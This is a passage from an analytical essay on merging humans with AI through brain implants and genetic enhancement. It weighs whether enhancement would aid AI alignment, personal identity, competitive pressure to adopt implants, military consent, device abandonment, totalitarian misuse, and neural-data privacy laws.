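Being much harder to fool, including by one's own ideas, could matter more than thinking faster, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that one in 20 proposed solutions is sound, and a panel of experts approves 90% of the sound ones but also 30% of the flawed ones. Out of 2,000 proposals, it approves 90 sound ones and 570 flawed ones, so an approved solution has only a 14% chance of working. If a cleverer panel approved just 1% of the flawed ones, that chance would rise to 83%, and the panel would not have to think as fast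 as an AI to achieve this.

This plan avoids the usual objection that augmentation is too slow, but only if the halt lasts, which conflicts with McConaghy's claim that AI has no brakes. Governments would have to maintain the halt for decades, even though companies and countries would have much to gain from breaking it. Unaugmented researchers would also keep working during those decades, so augmentation would have to achieve something they could not achieve in the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the plan depends on a halt and say that augmentation is no substitute for one.

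Augmented humans need not have implants. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much parents could gain by choosing, from several embryos, the one with the best genetic score for intelligence. They assumed that the scores of sibling embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points, and the best of a hundred would gain about 19. These figures assume a nearly perfect genetic test. If the test's predictions correlated at only 0.3 with the real genetic differences, the gain from ten embryos would be about 3.5 points.

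Repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory could add far more, perhaps as much as 65 points after five rounds. Scientists would first have to turn human stem cells into eggs and sperm, which they have done in mice. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who surveyed ways to make people much more intelligent in 2024, also saw more promise in genetic methods than in implants. Genetic methods would avoid the difficulty of writing to the brain and would give an AI no device to attack. But the children would need time to grow up. A child born in 2028 would turn 25 in 2053, about when Neuralink's implants would come into wide use if they took as long from the first patient as the average neurotechnology. Implants could also help adults who are already working on the problem, and surgeons could remove them if they did harm.

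### Whether greater intelligence brings better judgement

Cleverer people would make AI safe only if they wanted to and could recognise danger. niplav points out that the people building advanced AI are already very intelligent, so if their work threatens human survival, they lack something else, which niplav calls wisdom. An implant that made them cleverer but not wiser would bring the danger sooner.

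Another possible reading of the same evidence is that this kind of wisdom is not a separate quality, and that people come to worry about AI mainly because they happen to encounter the arguments and find them convincing. If so, greater intelligence would help, because people could consider more arguments and examine them faster. niplav leaves the question open, and the disagreement among today's experts does not settle it, since highly intelligent people who know the arguments well have reached opposite conclusions.

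Whether enhanced humans could keep control of advanced AI depends largely on who is enhanced. Suppose researchers need 10 years to build a superintelligence and 20 to learn how to align one. If everyone worked twice as fast, these times would fall to 5 and 10 years, and the superintelligence would still come first. If only the alignment researchers worked twice as fast, both groups would finish in 10 years. For this reason, niplav sees some hope in a company that supplied a powerful interface only to people working on alignment. But a company that refused most customers would need very patient investors, and its competitors could sell to everyone else.

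Enhanced people could themselves become a danger. Mineault and colleagues observe that exceptional intelligence has never guaranteed ethical behaviour, and that even an admirable person would be a questionable model for an AI. niplav worries that a small group of people with greatly enhanced intelligence might become drunk with power, or fail to cope with what they discovered about the world. Vinge's reviewer similarly feared a sinister elite. But niplav considers enhanced people less dangerous than an equally intelligent AI, because they would still share most of their biology and upbringing with everyone else.

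Enhancement might also change what people want. Cvitkovic imagines a device that raises its user's earnings while slightly reducing their empathy. The user might never have agreed to lose empathy, but afterward might see no reason to reverse the change. A device that increased empathy could do harm too, if it made a society too tolerant of people who hurt others.

Designers could try to improve judgement directly, as Cvitkovic's bias warnings are meant to do. Researchers could easily test one part of judgement by asking users for thousands of forecasts and checking whether events they called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. Testing whether a device helped people decide what to aim for would be much harder, because researchers would first have to agree on which decisions were wise.

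## Consent, coercion and identity in a merger

The merger argument's fifth claim also requires that the merged beings still be us. Before agreeing to a merger, a person would want to know whether they would survive it and what would happen to them if they refused.

### Whether the person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* that people who enhance their brains may lose their identity. She develops the argument in her book *Artificial You* (2019). Many supporters of merging think of a person as a pattern of information, like a program that can run on different computers. Schneider points out that a large upgrade changes the pattern. Someone who replaced their memory and their way of reasoning might therefore cease to exist, and a different, cleverer person would have their name and many of their memories. Supporters need to say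 how much change a person can survive, and she thinks they have no principled way to do so.

The danger is greater if a person is a living brain rather than a pattern. A chip is not living tissue even if it does exactly the same job, so on this view replacing enough of the brain would kill the person, even if their friends noticed no difference. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether a chip can support consciousness. If it cannot, the successor might talk and act like the original but feel nothing.

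David Chalmers, who with Clark had argued that Otto's notebook was part of his mind, defended gradual replacement in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In his example, a man called Dave exchanges 1% of his brain every month for circuits that do the same job. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. Chalmers argues as follows:

1. Each month, Dave is the same person as he was the month before.
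2. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.
3. So Dave after 100 months is the same person as Dave at the start.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive this process. The first premise is the weak point, because similar reasoning would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap after losing all its grains one at a time. Someone who thinks a person is a living brain can say Dave dies at some point in the process, even if nobody can name the month. The argument also assumes that the circuits change nothing about how Dave thinks. People would buy an enhancement because it changed how they think, so the argument does not answer Schneider's objection to large upgrades.

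In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and that both patients wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had been transplanted successfully, he would have survived. The two patients are different people, so they cannot both be him, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. But having two successors can hardly be as bad as dying. Parfit concluded that people should care about psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, whether or not the person who later has them is strictly the same person.

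These links come in degrees. If each annual upgrade kept 95% of them, fewer than half of the original links would remain after 14 upgrades. Parfit would say that this describes everything that happened, and that there is no further fact about whether the original person is still alive.

An implant that only adds a channel, like T15's speech decoder, preserves the user's identity on all three views. It replaces no brain tissue, so Chalmers's argument is not needed. It changes the pattern too little to raise Schneider's objection, and nearly all of Parfit's links remain. A channel that writes to the brain can be more disruptive. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man with Parkinson's disease whose deep brain stimulator let him move but also made him manic. Without it, he was bedridden but able to make his own decisions. The doctors switched it off and asked him what he wanted, and he chose to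 have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

The three views differ on an implant that takes over memory and planning. Schneider would warn that its owner might not survive. Chalmers could reassure the owner only if the device performed both functions exactly as the old tissue had. Parfit would ask how many of the owner's old memories and intentions the device preserved, and might regard a large loss as nearly as bad as death. Each upgrade would also change the person who must consent to the next, as with Cvitkovic's device that reduces empathy. The owner can switch the device off and reconsider as long as the original tissue is intact and in use. They would lose that safeguard if the tissue were gone or had lost the skill through disuse.

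### Refusing when colleagues accept

D. Scott Phoenix, who sold his AI company Vicarious to Google's parent Alphabet in 2022, expects few people to refuse a brain implant for long. At the TED conference in April 2026, he told the audience that a colleague would get one first, and that they would resist for a while, as they had with smartphones, and then give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, according to *Silicon Valley Wants to Put a Chip in Your Brain* (McHugh, 2026).

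A simple game shows how this could happen even if everyone would prefer a world without implants. Ana and Ben compete for promotion. Anyone who gets an implant gains 1 point from being more productive but loses 3 to the operation and its risks. If only one of them has an implant, that person also takes 5 points' worth of pay and promotion from the other.

| | Ben refuses | Ben adopts |
|---|---|---|
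| **Ana refuses** | Ana 0, Ben 0 | Ana −5, Ben +3 |
| **Ana adopts** | Ana +3, Ben −5 | Ana −2, Ben −2 |

Ana does better by adopting whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. They both adopt and end up 2 points worse off than if they had both refused. In general, if *g* is the gain in productivity, *b* the advantage over a colleague without an implant, and *c* the cost, people fall into this trap when

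*g* < *c* < *g* + *b*.

If *g* is greater than *c*, everyone gains and Phoenix's forecast is good news. If *c* is greater than *g* + *b*, nobody adopts. Present implants probably fall into this last case for healthy people, since saving a few seconds would rarely lead to a promotion. The trap arises only when an implant gives its user an advantage over colleagues but would not otherwise justify brain surgery. Doping in sport is a closer precedent than smartphones, which are cheap and can be put down. Sports authorities respond to doping by testing athletes and banning those who cheat.

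Governments could also intervene. US law has forbidden employers to use genetic information in hiring since 2008, and a similar law could cover implants. Such a law would not remove competition from self-employed people or from other countries.

Scott Alexander makes the opposite forecast in *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that people and AI will not merge by default, because people have never merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops. Lack of technology was not the only reason people kept their tools separate. Bostrom pointed out, for example, that separate tools are easier to upgrade. This history is good evidence against a merger for convenience, but it would count for less if people believed their lives depended on one.

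Phoenix told McHugh that people will not be able to control a "God brain" but have an opportunity to humanise it, and that those who stay behind will suffer badly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to the choice itself. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he suggests that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. The mistake would be building an AI that threatens them, so he would rather change the AI.

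Phoenix could reply that stopping dangerous AI requires companies and countries to agree, whereas each person can decide alone to get an implant. That makes a merger easier to start, but the decision would not be free, because people would be accepting surgery to escape a danger that others had created. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) notes that supporters usually present going beyond human limits as both a contest and inevitable. If people come to believe that a merger is inevitable, fewer will try to prevent the danger that is supposed to make it necessary.

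### Who would be left out

Émile Torres, an American philosopher, objects to the goal of merging with AI as well as the pressure to do so. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, accepts tools that improve human life, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, but opposes technology meant to replace human beings with digital successors. Torres thinks Altman's merger would ultimately replace them, and that "Team Human" should resist it through boycotts, protests and regulation. Torres also expects the rich to keep the merger for themselves and leave everyone else behind.

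Torres is right that Altman has talked about much more than faster interfaces. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he would love to upload his brain to the cloud. But Torres treats having a chatbot write an essay and uploading a brain as stages of one process, even though the student loses some practice and the upload may kill the person. Torres's evidence that the merger has begun is also weak. Two-thirds of a class of 350 students raised their hands when asked if they knew of a classmate who had used AI to write a whole assignment, which could happen even if only a few students had done it.

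The prediction about the rich is more plausible for the early years than for the long run, because a company worth billions has reason to sell to as many people as it can. But the first owners would probably be wealthy, and if the implants worked, these owners could use their advantage to stay ahead or to set the rules for everyone else. Such a divide would also undermine Altman's hope that a merger would put people and AI on one team, because people without implants would be left out. Joe Allen, a social conservative who contributes to Steve Bannon's *War Room*, told an interviewer that young people were being offered a future as pets "to the machines or to billionaires with machines".

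Children could not weigh the risks of enhancement or choose it for themselves. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on superintelligence, wants to delay having children until devices like Neuralink's can enhance them while their brains are still developing, according to Mint's *From Musk to Meta*. Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, has suggested that Wang may be counting on capabilities that will not work as he imagines. Even if they did work, a child enhanced that early might have no unenhanced mind to go back to by adulthood. Parents decide on medical treatment for sick children, but healthy children could usually wait until they are old enough to decide. Competition would make parents less willing to wait, because they might fear that their child would fall behind.

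### Soldiers

A soldier's consent to an implant is less clearly voluntary than a worker's, even when a commander asks for it, because a soldier may be punished for refusing an order, while a worker who refuses an implant can look for another job.

US law generally forbids the Defense Department from funding experiments on people without their informed consent. This protects volunteers in studies such as DARPA's N3 or the Air Force's project with Neurable, but it protects troops less once a device becomes standard equipment. In 1998 the Pentagon began ordering troops to take an anthrax vaccine, and it disciplined many who refused, until a federal court halted the compulsory programme in 2004.

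Pilots can be pressured to take a drug without a direct order. The US Air Force still approves the stimulant dextroamphetamine for fighting fatigue, according to Small Wars Journal. In the early 2000s, pilots signed a consent form that called its use voluntary but warned that a pilot who declined it when it seemed necessary might be judged unfit to fly the mission. The same arrangement could apply to a headset or an implant.

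James Giordano, who directs a centre for future warfare at the US National Defense University, told Marine Corps Times that enforced use of brain devices could provide "a very dystopian basis for behavioral control". Speaking for himself rather than the government, he called for continuing consent during and after service, with the right to opt out without penalty. Troops would also have to be told about newly discovered side effects and whether they would receive care if something went wrong. An army could offer this kind of consent for headphones, but would find it much harder for an implant that a unit relied on, because one soldier's withdrawal could endanger the others.

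Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* describes present military headsets, which monitor the brain, as a first step and devices that also stimulate it as the next. A soldier's consent to wear a fatigue monitor would not cover letting the device change their mood.

In 2020 the French defence ministry's ethics committee published an opinion on the "augmented soldier". It accepted research on augmentation, including implants, partly because France might otherwise fall behind its adversaries. But it ruled out changes that would reduce a soldier's control over the use of force, interfere with free will in combat, or make it harder to return to civilian life. The armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that France had no plans for invasive enhancements but that other countries might not share its scruples.

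The French condition about civilian life would be hard to meet if an implant had taken over memory or planning. If surgeons removed the implant at discharge, the veteran might lose memories and skills that had become part of them. If they left it in, someone would have to maintain it for decades, and the veteran might carry military software into a civilian job. A competent patient can normally refuse an operation, so an army that insisted on removing the implant would have to overrule a veteran's decision about their own brain. A device that only added a channel would be easier to give up, especially if worn outside the head. In *Re-constructing and Construing the Warfighter*, Annett, Shook and Giordano (2025) argue that enhanced people should remain in command of increasingly automated forces. This makes it more important that those people can still refuse.

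It is also unclear who would own a soldier's neural data. US privacy law mostly governs who may use and disclose health information, rather than who owns it. The main medical privacy rule allows doctors to give commanders information they need for a mission. Giordano wants neural data used only to benefit the person it comes from. Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist at the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns to protect brain data, warns that commanders might discriminate against soldiers whose brains do not respond well to training.

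Anonymous brain data may become identifiable. Pauzauskie says laboratory software can already narrow down a person's identity from recordings made with a medical EEG cap. Neurable says it encrypts the limited data it needs and that a hacker could not make sense of them. That may be true now, but a person cannot change their brain as they would a password, and better software could extract more from a recording stolen years earlier.

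### When the company stops supporting the device

Civilians also depend on the companies behind their implants, as the blind users of Second Sight's retinal implants discovered. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received a brain implant in a 15-person trial run by the US company NeuroVista. Electrodes on her brain detected signs of an approaching seizure, and a hand-held device warned her in time to take medication. When the company ran out of money, it asked the participants to have their implants removed. Leggett's still worked, and she and her husband tried to buy it, but she eventually had to give it up.

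Leggett had said she felt that she and the device had become one. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook studied her case in 2023 and argued that forcibly removing such an implant might violate human rights. Her device only added a channel and did not remember or plan for her. By the earlier tests, she would easily have remained the same person after its removal, yet she felt she had lost part of herself. An account of identity based on brain tissue or memories may therefore miss some of the harm.

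Regulators could require manufacturers to set aside money for future support. If supporting one user cost, hypothetically, $5,000 a year, 30 years of support would cost $150,000, more than the $100,000 assumed earlier for the implant and surgery. Setting that money aside would make implants much more expensive, though support would cost as much without a reserve. A company that stayed in business would also have power over its customers, because someone who relied on an implant to remember could hardly refuse a higher subscription fee.

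### An instrument of lasting totalitarian rule

A government with access to its citizens' brains could do more harm than any company. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften from within, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China did after Mao, when new leaders no longer wanted to continue as before. He guessed that a world totalitarian government had a 5% chance of arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. *A New X-Risk Factor: Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies similar reasoning to implants. A regime that could detect disloyalty in the brain, or suppress it by stimulation, might never face a successor or rival who wanted change.

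Nobody could do this with present technology. The brain-scan decoder that Tang's group built needed long training with each volunteer, and *Superintelligence Superintimate* adds that volunteers could disrupt it by thinking about something else. Surgery would also be too slow. A government with 100 teams, each doing five operations a day, would need about 274 years to implant 50 million people.

But the same teams could implant 10,000 senior officers and officials in 20 days. If Caplan is right about how such regimes end, those are the people a dictator would most want to control. Even if the device could not read their thoughts reliably, officials who believed that it could might not dare to plan a coup. Stimulation might be worse than surveillance. Doctors already use stimulation experimentally to relieve depression, and a regime might use it to calm people about things that ought to anger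 them.

The strength of this argument depends on how much an implant would add to informers, cameras and prisons, which have kept some regimes in power for decades. It would add most if it could reliably change what people want. The risk is therefore remote for implants that only read movement signals, but it grows with the two-way access to memory and planning that a full merger would require.

### What the law requires

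Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. By May 2026, four US states had passed laws on neural data, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had adopted an international recommendation.

| Measure | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution, amended 2021 | Brain activity and information derived from it | Laws on the use of science and technology must protect both |
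| Colorado, 2024 | Data from the brain or other nerves, if used to identify someone | Companies need consent to process the data |
| California, 2024 | Data from the brain or other nerves, but not inferences from other data | Consumers can limit some uses and disclosures |
| Connecticut, 2025 | Data from the brain and spinal cord | Companies need consent to process the data |
| Montana, 2025 | Data collected by neurotechnology | Companies need consent and must give people access to their data and delete it on request |
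| UNESCO's recommendation, 2025 | Neurotechnology in general | Governments should insist on consent and protect mental privacy, but are not bound to |

In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's amendment, ordering the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi, through a consumer headset.

The American laws protect people mainly as customers. Colorado's and Connecticut's privacy laws generally exclude people acting as employees, so they would do little for Ana if her employer asked to monitor her brain. None of the four state laws gives her a right to refuse an implant and keep her job. *Superintelligence Superintimate* warns that employers or insurers might eventually routinely require access to neural data for a job or an insurance policy. UNESCO's recommendation addresses the problem more directly. It warns against using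 neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity and advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people.

Supporters of regulation disagree about what to protect. Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of new technology at the University of Pennsylvania, told McHugh that neural data cannot yet reveal private thoughts, and that other data can already reveal anything neural data can. She would regulate inferences about people's mental states, whatever their source. California's law leaves out such inferences, so its definition of neural data would not cover a customer's mood inferred from eye movements. Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, would give neural data separate rules because thoughts and feelings are so intimate. Wexler's approach would protect more people today, but implants that can change a mental state as well as infer one might still need a special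 rule.

*Superintelligence Superintimate* proposes limiting which brain areas a commercial device may read. The device could record from the motor cortex, which is active when a person tries to speak or move, but would need further consent to record from areas involved in memory or private thought. This rule is useful for memory implants, but it would not fully protect users of speech implants, because Kunz and colleagues found inner speech in the motor cortex too. The keyword lock they tested would protect those users better.

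The MIND Act, a federal bill that three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how neural data can reveal thoughts and emotions and how to regulate that data. Ryan Field, who runs the neurotechnology company Kernel, wants federal rules because he thinks companies cannot work with 50 sets of state laws. Phoenix told McHugh that he broadly supports privacy protections but had not heard of any of the state legislation.
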